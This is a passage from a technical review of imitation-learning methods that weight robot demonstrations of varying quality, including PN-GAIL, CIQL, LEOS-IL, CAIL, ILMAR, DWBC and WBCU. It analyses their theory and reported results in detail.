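If the scores are true confidences, this is not an error. In every six samples, the optimal policy would on average have produced one of the five poor actions and 0.8 of the single good one, so it does take the "poor" action 56% of the time. The objection holds only if 0.2 is a rating of how good the action is. In the pendulum experiment that Liu and colleagues designed to show the problem, the scores were ratings, because they were the task's rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1. Four fifths of the demonstrations came from the worse of two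 policies. 2IWIL, IC-GAIL and plain GAIL all failed, while PN-GAIL learned a nearly optimal policy.

PN-GAIL adds a term that counts each demonstration as a negative example with weight 1 − r, where r is its confidence. With a perfect discriminator, the reward for a sample then cannot exceed −log(1 − r), however often the sample appears in the data. The limit is 0.22 for r = 0.2 and 1.61 for r = 0.8, so a frequent bad action can no longer outscore a rare good one. PN-GAIL had the highest returns on all six tasks that Liu and colleagues tried. Its results were only slightly worse when the labelled share was reduced from 20% to 1% on Ant and to 3% on Hopper. Since people are more likely to give ratings than probabilities, this robustness may matter more in practice than 2IWIL's cleaner theory. However, the labels were again computed rather than given by people.

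### A geometric rule instead of a rater

In *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) regard scoring every data point as impractical for people and scoring whole trajectories as too coarse. Their method, CIQL, uses no labels and computes each score from a rule. At each step, it measures the angle between the robot gripper's direction of movement and the direction to the target. A move straight at the target gets a confidence close to 1. The confidence falls to 0.5 at half of a preset "noise angle", and any move beyond the noise angle counts as noise.

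Unlike the scores, the demonstrations came from people, who used a haptic device (a hand controller with force feedback) to steer a simulated arm toward an object and grasp it. Bu and colleagues sorted the recordings by length into 30 better ones (100 to 150 steps), 30 worse (200 to 400 steps) and 30 that failed to finish within 500 steps, or 25 seconds.

CIQL has two versions, which correspond to the two methods of Wu and colleagues. One weights samples by r/α, so noise with a confidence of zero drops out. The other matches mixtures, as IC-GAIL does, and gives noise a negative reward. On 30 trajectories of mixed quality, the underlying unweighted method succeeded in 27.7% of attempts. Discarding the noise raised this to 51.4%, and also weighting the remaining samples raised it to 82.2%. Penalising the noise raised it to 91.9%. Across all eight data combinations tested, penalising noise gained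 40.3 percentage points on average and the version that drops it gained 30.1, so bad samples can evidently be useful as examples of what to avoid.

Penalising noise is riskier when the scores are wrong. The best noise angles were between 20° and 60°. At 10° the rule treated some good moves as noise, and the version that penalises noise performed worse because it penalised those moves. A team that cannot test several angles would not know which range works well.

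The rule also contains much of the solution. It requires the target's position, and a controller that moved the gripper straight there would get a perfect score at every step. The rule doesn't cover the grasp, so Bu and colleagues assigned the grasping samples values between 1 and 2 by hand. Because these values exceed 1, they are weights and can't be probabilities. In a block-stacking task, where the rule applied only to the approach, the success rate for grasping rose from 32.9% to 66.2%, but success at the whole task rose only from 1.5% to 7.5%. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the angle is hard to set for tasks that require moving around an obstacle.

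### Comparisons and sparse quality labels

*Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* requires even less of an annotator than a ranking does. The annotator compares pairs of demonstrations and has to be right only when their quality differs substantially. These comparisons sort the demonstrations into a better pool and a worse pool, though both still contain expert and non-expert data.

Two impure pools are enough to recover the expert's distribution if the share of expert data in each is known. Suppose the better pool is 60% expert and the worse pool 20%. Subtracting the worse pool's distribution from twice the better pool's then gives the expert's distribution, because the non-expert parts cancel (2 × 40% − 80% = 0). As Pan and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the two shares from the data and rewrites GAIL's objective accordingly, so the annotator never states a probability. But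 the result depends on the estimated shares and becomes more sensitive to errors as the pools become more alike. If the shares were 45% and 35%, the multipliers would be 6.5 and −5.5 instead of 2 and −1, which would amplify any sampling error in either pool.

*Learning to Discern* (2023), or L2D, starts from sparse quality annotations on human demonstrations. It mainly addresses differences in style between equally skilled operators, which can mislead a classifier. According to Pan and colleagues, L2D combines the annotations with a learned representation of how behaviour unfolds over time to recognise good demonstrations across different styles. 2IWIL has no such safeguard, and it assumes that the labelled samples are drawn at random from the whole dataset. That assumption would be false if a team had scored only its two most reliable operators.

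A human can also judge the policy's own attempts. In *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024) learn a reward from a limited number of pairwise human preferences. Their method, PAIL, uses this reward both to weight the demonstrations and to select the policy's best new trajectories, which it adds to the data as training proceeds. The policy can therefore become better than anything in the original demonstrations, which is much harder when weighting a fixed dataset. Cao and colleagues report that PAIL beat the baselines by 73.2% across one synthetic task and two locomotion benchmarks. However, if the reward overrates some bad behaviour, PAIL will both give more weight to demonstrations that show it and add new examples of it.

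### Names and a single expert answer

Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, needs almost no quality labels. It is told which demonstrator produced each sample, and its only quality labels are five expert answers, each about a single sample. In their tests on Ant, one answer worked about as well as five.

A classifier that predicts who supplied a sample can also indicate whether the sample is optimal. Suppose that two demonstrators supply equally many samples, and that 90% of the first one's samples are optimal but only 10% of the second one's. An optimal sample then comes from the first demonstrator with probability 0.9, and a non-optimal sample with probability 0.1. If the classifier gives the first demonstrator a probability of 0.9, the sample is almost certainly optimal; if it gives 0.5, the sample could be either. In practice these percentages are unknown, so LEOS-IL starts with random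 guesses, trains the scoring model with them, and uses the fraction of each demonstrator's samples that score above 0.5 as the next guess. If the estimates are nearly the same for all demonstrators, it starts again with new guesses.

Pan and colleagues tested this with six simulated demonstrators of 5,000 samples each. When the share of optimal samples ranged from 10% for the worst demonstrator to 90% for the best, the scoring model classified over 99.9% of the samples correctly. The resulting policy scored 6,085 on Ant, compared with 1,387 for GAIL on all the data and 5,660 for GAIL on only the optimal samples. On HalfCheetah it scored 8,751, compared with 9,278 for GAIL on only the optimal samples. Both HalfCheetah scores were far below the 15,948 of the policy that produced the optimal samples.

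The demonstrators were harder to tell apart when between 5% and 15% of each one's samples were optimal. Between the best and the worst demonstrator, an optimal sample then comes from the best with a probability of 0.75, and a non-optimal one with a probability of 0.47. On Ant, 52% of the samples that the model first marked as optimal were actually optimal. LEOS-IL corrects such mistakes while the policy trains, by comparing the demonstrations with the policy's own early, poor attempts and relabelling the demonstrations. This raised the proportion to 98%, and the policy scored 5,932, compared with 3,316 without relabelling.

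These tests favoured the method in two ways. Each simulated demonstrator mixed samples from the same good policy and the same bad one, so the assumption that people differ only in their proportions was true by construction. The relabelling step also requires a rough estimate of how much of the data is optimal, and Pan and colleagues used the correct figure. In the harder test on Ant, where the true share was 10%, the return fell from 5,932 to 3,663 when they set the figure to 15%, and to 1,757 at 20%. Setting it too low, to 5%, did almost no harm. A team using the method on its own recordings would have to estimate this share, perhaps by having someone score a small random sample, and would do better to guess low.

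## Learning weights from a few rankings

2IWIL needs numerical scores, so it cannot use a ranking of trajectories directly. CAIL (confidence-aware imitation learning), developed by Zhang and colleagues, uses the ranking to test the trained model. It learns a reward function from weighted demonstrations and checks whether this function puts the ranked trajectories in the right order. If it does not, CAIL changes the weights, including those of samples that nobody ranked.

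Learning the weights is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another. The inner optimisation finds the model parameters θ that minimise an ordinary weighted imitation loss for the current weights w. The outer optimisation finds the weights that minimise a second loss, which measures how badly the resulting model does on the ranking. An exact solution would require training the model to convergence after every small change to the weights. CAIL instead takes a single gradient step each time.

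### How a weight changes

Each iteration has three steps, with a step size μ for the model and ν for the weights:

1. Trial update: θ' = θ − μ · ∇L_in(θ, w)
2. Weight step: w_new = w − ν · ∇_w L_out(θ')
3. Real update: θ_new = θ − μ · ∇L_in(θ, w_new)

The trial update only serves to connect the weights to the outer loss, and CAIL discards θ' afterwards. Suppose the inner loss is the sum of w_i · ℓ_i(θ), where ℓ_i is the loss on sample i. Raising w_i a little then shifts θ' in the direction −∇ℓ_i(θ), by an amount proportional to μ. By the chain rule,

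∂L_out(θ')/∂w_i = −μ · ⟨∇L_out(θ'), ∇ℓ_i(θ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in roughly the same direction. The weight step subtracts this derivative, so w_i changes by νμ times the dot product. A sample gains weight if learning from it would lower the outer loss and loses weight if doing so would raise that loss.

In a simple example, the policy is a single number, a steering angle θ, which is currently 0. Sample A recorded an angle of 1 and sample B an angle of −2. The loss on each sample is half the squared distance between θ and the recorded angle, so its gradient is θ minus that angle, which is −1 for A and 2 for B. The outer loss is half the squared distance between θ and a trusted angle of 1. Both weights start at 1, with μ = 0.1 and ν = 2.

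The two gradients add up to 1, so the trial update moves θ to −0.1, away from the trusted angle. The outer gradient at that point is −1.1. Its product with A's gradient is 1.1 and with B's is −2.2, and multiplying these by νμ = 0.2 gives weight changes of +0.22 and −0.44. The new weights are 1.22 for A and 0.56 for B. The weighted gradients now add up to −1.22 + 1.12 = −0.10, so the real update moves θ to 0.01, toward the trusted angle.

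A dot product measures whether a sample helps the model at its current point in training, not whether the sample is good. If θ had started at 2, beyond the trusted angle, both samples would pull it back in the right direction. B would pull harder because it is further away, so its weight would rise by 0.4 and A's by only 0.1. Such errors should shrink as the model improves, but a sample's weight at any one moment is not a reliable rating of its quality.

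The idea comes from image classification. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, derived the same dot product for training images with wrong labels, using the loss on a small set of correctly labelled images as the outer loss. For every batch, they start the weights at zero, take one gradient step, set any negative weights back to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to one. They keep the weights non-negative because minimising a negative loss tends to make training unstable. CAIL's update rule doesn't clip negative weights, and it keeps each sample's weight from one iteration to the next.

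### The reward model and the ranking loss

CAIL can in principle use any imitation method that has a suitable outer loss. Zhang and colleagues chose AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), a relative of GAIL in which the discriminator also supplies a reward function. The discriminator has the same objective as in 2IWIL, with the learned weight w(x) in place of r(x)/α, and the policy learns to maximise the reward log d(x) − log(1 − d(x)). Zhang and colleagues write this reward as a loss to be minimised, which would train the policy to behave unlike the demonstrations, so the sign is presumably an error.

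CAIL's outer loss compares ranked trajectories in pairs by their total discounted learned reward. The loss for a pair is zero if the better trajectory has the higher total, and otherwise it is the difference between the totals. For example, if the better trajectory gets 40 and the worse one 55, the loss is 15. When the totals are within 0.00001 of each other, a smooth curve replaces the corner in the loss, because the theory requires a continuous gradient.

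Once every pair is in the right order, apart from near ties, the outer loss and its gradient are zero, so the weights stop changing even if they are imperfect. Many reward functions can rank ten trajectories correctly, and some of those functions would lead to a poor policy. The weights that minimise the ranking loss therefore may not give the policy with the highest return.

CAIL also rescales the weights so that their mean is 1, which means one sample's weight can rise only if others fall. Without this, a general rise in the weights would make the demonstrations' half of the discriminator loss count for more than the policy's half. The ideal weight, r/α, also has a mean of 1, so CAIL, unlike IC-GAIL and LEOS-IL, doesn't need an estimate of α.

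### What the two theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove two convergence theorems, and neither guarantees good weights.

Theorem 1 guarantees that the outer loss never rises from one iteration to the next if two conditions hold. First, the outer and inner gradients must be aligned at every step, meaning that their dot product is at least C times the squared length of the inner gradient, for some constant C. Second, the step size μ must be at most 2C/L, where L limits how quickly the outer gradient can change. The algorithm does not ensure alignment, so in the proof the model is updated only when the alignment condition holds. The three steps above do not include this check. If they did, the outer loss would not rise under any weights, even random ones, because the check would reject every harmful update.

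The method of Ren and colleagues ensures the alignment by giving positive weight only to samples whose gradients align with the outer gradient, so the weighted sum of those gradients aligns with it too. CAIL's weights, by contrast, carry over from earlier iterations and can move the model in a direction that no longer helps.

Theorem 2 bounds the speed of convergence. If training runs for T iterations with μ = C₂/T and ν = C₁/√T, where C₁ and C₂ are constants, then at some point the squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights is at most on the order of 1/√T. A small gradient would normally suggest that the weights are close to a point where no small change can improve them.

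In this case the gradient is small because μ is small. The weights affect the outer loss only through the trial update, so the derivative contains the factor μ. Equation 31 in the proof bounds the length of the gradient by μσσ₁, where the constants σ and σ₁ limit how steep the losses are. With μ = C₂/T, the squared gradient is at most on the order of 1/T², which is much smaller than the theorem's bound. This holds at every iteration and for any weights, so even weights that favoured the worst demonstrations would satisfy the theorem.

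With these step sizes the weights also hardly move. Each step changes the weights by at most νμσσ₁, so over all T iterations they move at most C₁C₂σσ₁/√T. Training a hundred times longer would cut this limit to a tenth. A more informative theorem would divide the gradient by μ and show that the remaining dot products become small.

*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019), an earlier method for weighting training examples, already used essentially the same pair of step sizes in its convergence theorem. In practice the step sizes are settings to tune, so the case for CAIL rests on its experiments. On the simulated Ant robot, CAIL worked well with ν anywhere from 0.001 to 100, but μ had to stay between 0.00003 and 0.0003.

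### Returns on four tasks

The first two tasks are standard simulations: Reacher, in which a two-link arm moves its tip to a target, and Ant. For each, Zhang and colleagues took the final policy from a reinforcement-learning run and four earlier versions of it, the worst of which did worse than acting at random. Each policy supplied a fifth of the 200 trajectories. In the other two tasks, a robot arm, simulated in one and real in the other, picks up a bottle, moves it around an obstacle and puts it on a platform. These demonstrations were hand-crafted and ranged from nearly optimal trajectories to collisions. In each task, only 5% of the trajectories, or ten, were ranked, which gives 45 pairs.

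The table compares CAIL with the most informative of its seven baselines. T-REX learns a reward function from the same rankings and trains a policy on it by reinforcement learning. The last row is the optimal return reported by Zhang and colleagues. Each entry is the mean return and its standard deviation over training runs.

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
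| CAIL | −7.8 ± 1.5 | 3826 ± 940 | −63 ± 51 | −34 ± 1 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 ± 3.8 | 3474 ± 272 | −121 ± 123 | −52 ± 7 |
| AIRL, no weights | −25.9 ± 2.3 | 3016 ± 1029 | −237 ± 230 | −598 ± 752 |
| T-REX | −66.4 ± 21.3 | −1868 ± 318 | −1934 ± 381 | −2004 ± 33 |
| Optimum | −4.3 | 4787 | −35 | −31 |

CAIL has the best average on all four tasks, but its leads on Ant and the simulated arm could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report one-sided t-tests against the "closest baseline", with p-values of 0.14 on Ant and 0.097 on the simulated arm, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values are 0.0000054 on Reacher and 0.021 on the real arm.

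The paper tests the significance of CAIL's advantage over T-REX on Reacher and over AIRL on the real arm, although 2IWIL came closer to CAIL on both tasks. This choice of baselines did not make CAIL's advantage look more significant. The published p-values match the means and standard deviations if each method had ten training runs (the paper gives the number as ten in one place and five in another). If there were ten runs, the same test against 2IWIL gives p-values below 0.0001 on both tasks, because 2IWIL's results vary much less from run to run than those of T-REX on Reacher or AIRL on the real arm.

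The *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) also gives success rates over 100 trials. On the simulated arm, both CAIL and 2IWIL always succeeded, so CAIL's higher return there reflects shorter paths. On the real arm, CAIL succeeded in all trials, 2IWIL in 83 and AIRL in 33. T-REX never succeeded on either arm.

2IWIL was the best baseline on every task even though its input was unsuitable. Zhang and colleagues had only rankings, so they gave the best-ranked trajectory a score of 1, the worst a score of 0 and spaced the others evenly between them. Ten such scores average 0.5, but only 20% of the demonstrations on Reacher and Ant were optimal. The second-best trajectory gets 0.89 even if a clearly worse policy produced it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are probably inaccurate and attribute 2IWIL's weaker results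 to this. The experiment therefore shows that CAIL makes better use of a ranking, but not how it would compare with 2IWIL given real confidence scores.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the best policy's trajectories from the Ant data, leaving no optimal demonstrations, CAIL again had the highest return, this time with a clear lead over 2IWIL (p = 0.0067). Unweighted AIRL first improved and then declined. According to Zhang and colleagues, it learned some good actions early but ended near the average quality of the data. CAIL also gave higher weights, on average, to demonstrations from better policies.

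### One comparison worked as well as thousands

Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of ranked trajectories on Reacher.

| Share ranked | Trajectories | Pairs | CAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1 | −8.0 ± 2.4 | −83.7 ± 18.6 |
| 2% | 4 | 6 | −8.7 ± 3.6 | −85.8 ± 15.3 |
| 5% | 10 | 45 | −7.3 ± 2.0 | −82.3 ± 10.2 |
| 10% | 20 | 190 | −8.1 ± 2.9 | −73.2 ± 21.6 |
| 20% | 40 | 780 | −7.1 ± 1.7 | −91.8 ± 15.4 |
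| 50% | 100 | 4,950 | −7.5 ± 2.3 | −38.6 ± 35.8 |
| 100% | 200 | 19,900 | −7.8 ± 3.0 | −27.2 ± 37.2 |

Zhang and colleagues take this to show that CAIL uses its labels efficiently. T-REX has to learn the whole reward function from the ranking, while CAIL learns it from the demonstrations and needs the ranking only to correct the weights. If the result holds elsewhere, CAIL needs less labelling than any method that relies on confidence scores, because an annotator only has to decide which of two trajectories is better.

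But this result is almost too good, because unweighted AIRL scored −25.9 on this task. A single comparison would account for the entire improvement of about 18 points, and the other 19,899 would add nothing. That comparison also affects the weights only while the reward function ranks the pair incorrectly. Reacher may be unusually easy. Its bad demonstrations spin around without reaching the target, so one good and one bad example may be enough to tell them apart. However, two trajectories drawn at random would come from the same policy about one time in five, and comparing them would then reveal much less.

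Part of the gain may also come from something other than the ranking. A run with the ranking reversed or shuffled would test this, but the published comparisons do not include one. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, random weights did almost as well as learned ones. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 40% of the labels at random. Accuracy was 68.0% with ordinary training, 86.9% with learned weights, and 86.1% with weights drawn at random for every batch. The random weights apparently helped by keeping the network from memorising wrong labels.

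Random weights did worse when all the wrong labels were for the same class, which is closer to a demonstrator with a consistent bad habit. They reached 69.5%, compared with 86.7% for learned weights. A simpler method still came close, reaching 85.2% by stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same trusted data (ten correctly labelled images per class).

### A version for behavioral cloning

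CAIL has to run the policy in the environment while it learns. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the same three-step idea to behavioral cloning, which needs only recorded data. Its method, ILMAR, replaces the ranking with a single expert trajectory. The outer loss is the average of −log π(a|s) over that trajectory after the policy's update, so a sample gains weight if learning from it makes the expert's actions more probable.

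ILMAR computes each sample's weight with a network, the action ranker, rather than storing it. The network takes a state and two actions, the demonstrator's and the current policy's, and estimates the probability that the demonstrator's is better. That probability is the weight if it exceeds one half; otherwise the weight is zero. A mediocre demonstration can therefore have a positive weight early in training, when the policy is still worse, and zero weight later. The network also learns from a second loss, based on comparisons whose outcomes Fan and colleagues assume: expert actions are better than the policy's, and any demonstrated action is better than a random one.

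They tested ILMAR on four simulated robots with a supplementary set of 400 expert trajectories and between 100 and 1,600 worse ones. With 100 worse trajectories there was little to gain, since plain cloning already scored 98.4 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 the expert. With 1,600, the results were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 71.0 |
| Best existing method | 77.3 |
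| ILMAR, outer loss only | 58.6 |
| ILMAR, comparisons only | 87.8 |
| ILMAR, both | 93.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the comparisons. Adding the outer loss gained another 5.4 points, but on its own it did worse than plain cloning, and its results depended heavily on the random seed. On the Humanoid robot, the outer loss alone had an average return of 2443 with a standard deviation of 1959, compared with 6872 ± 114 for the comparisons alone. The outer loss ended up higher without the comparisons than with them, so the method had failed to fit even the single expert trajectory, and overfitting to that trajectory does not seem to explain the poor results.

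The margin over other methods is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Fan and colleagues tuned the balance between the two losses separately for each robot in this setting, while the other methods used their published settings. When they fixed the balance and gave every method five expert trajectories, ILMAR scored 90.9 and Li and colleagues' weighting method scored 84.9. Adding the outer loss to that method raised its score to 90.0, close to ILMAR's. This suggests that the outer loss works best as a correction to a weighting rule that is already reasonable.

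The theory does not settle the matter here either. Fan and colleagues adapt Theorem 1 from CAIL, and their proof, like CAIL's, assumes that the policy is updated only when the gradients are aligned, but the algorithm does not check for this.

### Computing cost and tiny outer sets

Ranking ten trajectories takes a person a few minutes, so the main burden of bilevel weighting is computation. Each iteration needs the trial update, a gradient through that update, and the real update. Ren and colleagues put the total at about three times the computation of ordinary training. CAIL also needs practice runs in the environment. A training run took about 21 minutes on Reacher, 5 hours on Ant, 12 hours on the simulated arm and 39 hours on the real arm. A team using a real robot has to be willing to let it move around half-trained for that long.

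The outer set may also be too small to determine the weights. On Reacher, CAIL adjusts 10,000 weights, one for each state-action pair, and in the smallest test it had only one comparison to guide them. Many sets of weights would satisfy that comparison. Experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that a small outer set can be enough for images. With only 15 correctly labelled images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by just 2 percentage points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. But a labelled image gives the correct answer, while a comparison of two trajectories doesn't show which of their many actions made one better than the other.

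CAIL and ILMAR continue from the current model after each weight change, which creates a further difficulty. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, showed that a model trained this way can absorb a surprising amount of information about the outer objective, even if there are only a few outer parameters. The model may then do well on that objective partly because of the earlier weights it was trained with, and a new model trained with only the final weights may do worse. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023) found that training this way also drives many weights to zero and leads to worse solutions. It proposes a small step size for the weights, which can slow convergence.

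*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies bilevel weights to preferences instead of demonstrations, fine-tuning on pairs of responses, some with the wrong response marked as preferred. It proves that ideal weights would give the same result as training on correct labels if the model can represent any function and the outer preferences match the true ones exactly, which a handful of rankings can't do.

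A team can test for overfitting by ranking a few more trajectories and keeping them out of training. If the learned reward orders the training pairs correctly but does little better than chance on the new pairs, the weights have overfitted to the trajectories ranked for training. Training a new model with the final weights held fixed would show whether the weights are useful by themselves.

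## Weighting by resemblance to a small expert set

A team that has a few demonstrations from a trusted expert doesn't need anyone to score or rank the remaining, supplementary ones. It can train a discriminator to separate the expert set from the supplementary set, then give more weight to the supplementary samples that most resemble the expert's. These methods differ in how they train the discriminator and how they turn its output d(x), a number between 0 and 1, into a weight.

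### Why a plain classifier rejects good samples

The simplest discriminator treats expert samples as positive examples and supplementary samples as negative ones. Training minimises

average over expert samples of −log d(x) + average over supplementary samples of −log(1 − d(x))

As Xu and colleagues point out, this loss drives the output to 1 for every expert sample and 0 for every supplementary sample. The good supplementary samples, which the method is meant to find, therefore get 0 as well.

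A network has to memorise the samples to do this, which is easy with continuous sensor readings because hardly any two samples are identical. If the same samples recurred in both sets, the loss would instead be lowest at

d(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_S(x))

where p_E and p_S are the distributions of expert and supplementary samples. Suppose that a tenth of the supplementary set came from the expert. A sample that only the expert would produce is then ten times as frequent in the expert set as in the supplementary set, and its d is 10/11, or 0.91. So the output can still be informative even though some of the labels are wrong.

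### The correction from positive-unlabeled learning

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning removes the effect of the wrong labels from the loss. It requires a positive share η, which in this section means the fraction of the supplementary set that is as good as the expert's data. The supplementary distribution is then η · p_E + (1 − η) · p_bad, and the penalty −log(1 − d) on supplementary samples splits in the same proportions. The part that falls on good samples is the mistake. Its size can be estimated from the expert set, so the PU loss subtracts it:

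η · (average over expert samples of −log d) + (average over supplementary samples of −log(1 − d)) − η · (average over expert samples of −log(1 − d))

In expectation, the remainder is the loss of an ordinary classifier with correct labels. It is lowest at d(x) = η · p_E(x)/p_S(x), which is the confidence of a supplementary sample.

The correction doesn't stop a network from memorising the expert samples, and the loss can then fall without limit, as it can in 2IWIL. The PU loss also doesn't estimate η, so the team has to supply a value.

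### DWBC: a discriminator that uses the policy

Xu and colleagues use the PU loss in DWBC (discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning), which trains the policy and the discriminator together. Their discriminator takes the state, the action, and log π(a|s), the log-probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded action. They justify including log π(a|s) with the example of an expert set that contains only the ends of trajectories. Early states in the supplementary set then look nothing like the expert set, even if they come from an expert. A policy that has begun to learn the expert's behavior assigns expert actions a higher probability, which helps the discriminator recognize them.

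This extra input also means that the policy affects the discriminator's loss. Xu and colleagues have the policy push that loss up, because training against the worst case should make the discriminator more robust. By the chain rule, the effect of log π on the loss is the slope of the loss with respect to d, times the slope of d with respect to log π. They drop the second factor, which is unknown, and use the first as a weight in behavioral cloning:

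- weight of a supplementary sample: 1/(1 − d)
- weight of an expert sample: k − η/(d(1 − d))

The constant k keeps ordinary cloning of the expert set in the objective. The paper calls this constant α, but this report uses α for the optimal share. In all their experiments, Xu and colleagues set k to 7.5 and η to 0.5, clip d to between 0.1 and 0.9, and update the discriminator once every 100 policy updates.

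The derivation is only a heuristic, since the factor it drops may differ from sample to sample. Oddly, it also makes the expert's samples count for less when they are recognised as the expert's. With these settings, an expert sample has a weight of 5.5 when d is 0.5, but only 1.94 when d is 0.9. If k were below 5.56, the weight at 0.9 would be negative and training would push the policy away from the expert's own actions. Xu and colleagues require only that k is at least 1 and η is less than 1, which doesn't rule this out. If η is changed, keeping k above 11.1 times η avoids the problem.

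### What the clipping implies

With d clipped to between 0.1 and 0.9, the weight 1/(1 − d) of a supplementary sample ranges from 1.11 to 10. If there are ten bad samples for every good one and the discriminator is perfect, the good sample has a weight of 10 and the ten bad samples have a total weight of 11.1, so the good data gets only 47% of the supplementary weight. With the same clipping, the ratio d/(1 − d) would give the good sample a weight of 9 and the ten bad samples a total of 1.1, raising the good data's share to 89%.

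The two formulas differ by exactly one, because 1/(1 − d) = 1 + d/(1 − d). DWBC in effect adds the ratio d/(1 − d) to the weight of 1 that each supplementary sample has in plain cloning. Even without clipping, a sample that is certainly bad would therefore keep a weight of 1. The upper limit on d prevents the good samples from gaining enough weight to make the bad ones negligible.

The expert set partly offsets this. DWBC averages over the two sets separately, so in the example the expert set has about as much total weight as the supplementary set. Bad samples then account for 26% of the total weight, compared with 45% if every weight were 1.

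### How DWBC performed

Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on three groups of datasets, 36 in total, with five random seeds per dataset. In the first group, four simulated robots learn to run or hop from ten expert trajectories and 1,000 random ones. The expert set contains seven, four or one of the expert trajectories, and the rest are hidden in the supplementary set. The second group uses recordings of mixed quality for the same robots, and the expert set is part of the best 5% of trajectories. In the third group, a simulated hand manipulates a pen, a door, a hammer and a ball.

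The DWBC paper compares DWBC with cloning the expert set alone and with two earlier methods that also use an expert set. ORIL learns a reward function and uses it for offline reinforcement learning, while DemoDICE weights samples by a conservative version of the density ratio. The table averages the paper's scores over the tasks in each row, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert.

| Supplementary data | Expert trajectories | Expert-only cloning | ORIL | DemoDICE | DWBC |
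|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly random | 7 | 67 | 37 | 53 | 82 |
| Mostly random | 4 | 58 | 22 | 56 | 74 |
| Mostly random | 1 | 21 | 23 | 9 | 51 |
| Mixed quality | 1 to 51 | 46 | 58 | 9 | 57 |
| Hand tasks | 10 to 70 | 44 | 12 | 15 | 53 |

DWBC clearly leads when the bad data is random, but it does no better than ORIL on data of mixed quality, which is the more realistic case. Xu and colleagues claim the best score on 27 of the 36 datasets, but their results show 26, including a tie. A few of the wins are negligible, such as a score of 1.5 against 0 on one hand task. On the door task with 70 expert trajectories, DWBC scored 5, while cloning the expert set alone scored 31.

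In the first three rows, the data always include the same ten expert trajectories, so the drop from 82 to 51 comes from labelling fewer of them. A perfect discriminator would find the unlabelled ones. The drop varies widely across the robots, perhaps partly because the weights have a limited range. For the datasets with one labelled trajectory, the next table shows the share of the supplementary weight that a perfect discriminator would give to the nine unlabelled expert trajectories.

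| Robot | Bad samples per good one | Good samples' share of the weight | DWBC score | Expert-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2.2 | 80% | 90 | 46 |
| Hopper | 2.4 | 79% | 87 | 24 |
| Ant | about 21 | about 30% | 26 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 111 | 7% | 3 | 1 |

HalfCheetah has far more bad samples because its random trajectories run for the full 1,000 steps, while random Hopper trajectories end after about 22, when the robot falls over. If the weights were the ratio d/(1 − d), with the same clip, good samples would get 42% of the total weight on HalfCheetah instead of 7%. The scores follow the weight shares closely, but Ant and HalfCheetah also did worst with expert-only cloning, so they may be harder to learn from so little data.

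All these experiments used the same η, k and clip, and the discriminator always had log π as an input. They show that the combination can work, but not which parts are necessary. The log π input could even do harm. Bad samples always keep some weight, so the policy learns to give them a higher probability too, and the discriminator may then misclassify them as expert samples.

DWBC trains quickly. A run of 500,000 steps took 1 hour 44 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for plain cloning and 8 hours 40 minutes for ORIL. The discriminator can also help a team choose between trained policies without running them on a robot. Xu and colleagues tested this on nine policies for each of three tasks. They gave the discriminator the expert's samples together with each policy's log-probabilities, and its average output ranked nearly every pair of policies correctly. A policy that has memorised the expert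 set might rank too high, because the test reuses those samples.

### WBCU: the density ratio itself

Li and colleagues keep the plain classifier and change how they use its output. Their method is WBCU (weighted behavioral cloning with the union dataset), later renamed ISW-BC. Its discriminator separates the expert set from the union of both sets. If p_U is the distribution of the union, the best possible output is p_E/(p_E + p_U), and so

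d/(1 − d) = p_E/p_U

If the expert is optimal, this is the importance weight r/α from the Bayes identity, and the method does not require the positive share as an input. According to Li and colleagues, DWBC loses this connection to importance weighting because its discriminator also depends on log π, so the discriminator's output may not reflect how often the expert produces a sample.

The identity requires the true ratio, which has to be estimated from a small expert set. Proposition 2 in their paper shows how badly this can go. If the discriminator is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, its best output uses the observed frequencies in the two sets. The weighted frequency of a pair in the union is then

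(frequency in the union) × (frequency in the expert set)/(frequency in the union) = frequency in the expert set

The result is exactly the policy that the expert set alone would have given, no matter how many supplementary samples are added. An excellent action that appears fifty times in the supplementary set but never in the expert set gets a weight of zero, because the table has memorised the expert set, just as a flexible network can.

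Any improvement over expert-only cloning therefore has to come from generalisation. The discriminator must be smooth, giving similar outputs for similar samples, so that a supplementary sample can gain weight from a nearby expert sample.

### What Theorem 5 guarantees

Theorem 5 gives a condition under which a smooth discriminator separates the good supplementary samples from the bad. The discriminator scores each sample by taking the dot product of a feature vector φ(x) and a parameter vector θ, then applies the sigmoid function to the score to get d. Li and colleagues assume that some θ gives every good sample a positive score and every bad one a negative score. The margin of a θ is the lowest score among the good samples minus the highest score among the bad ones.

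Let θ_best be the parameter vector of length 1 with the largest margin, and θ_trained the one that training finds. The proof first limits the distance between them:

distance ≤ √(2 · [L(θ_best) − L(θ_trained)]/τ)

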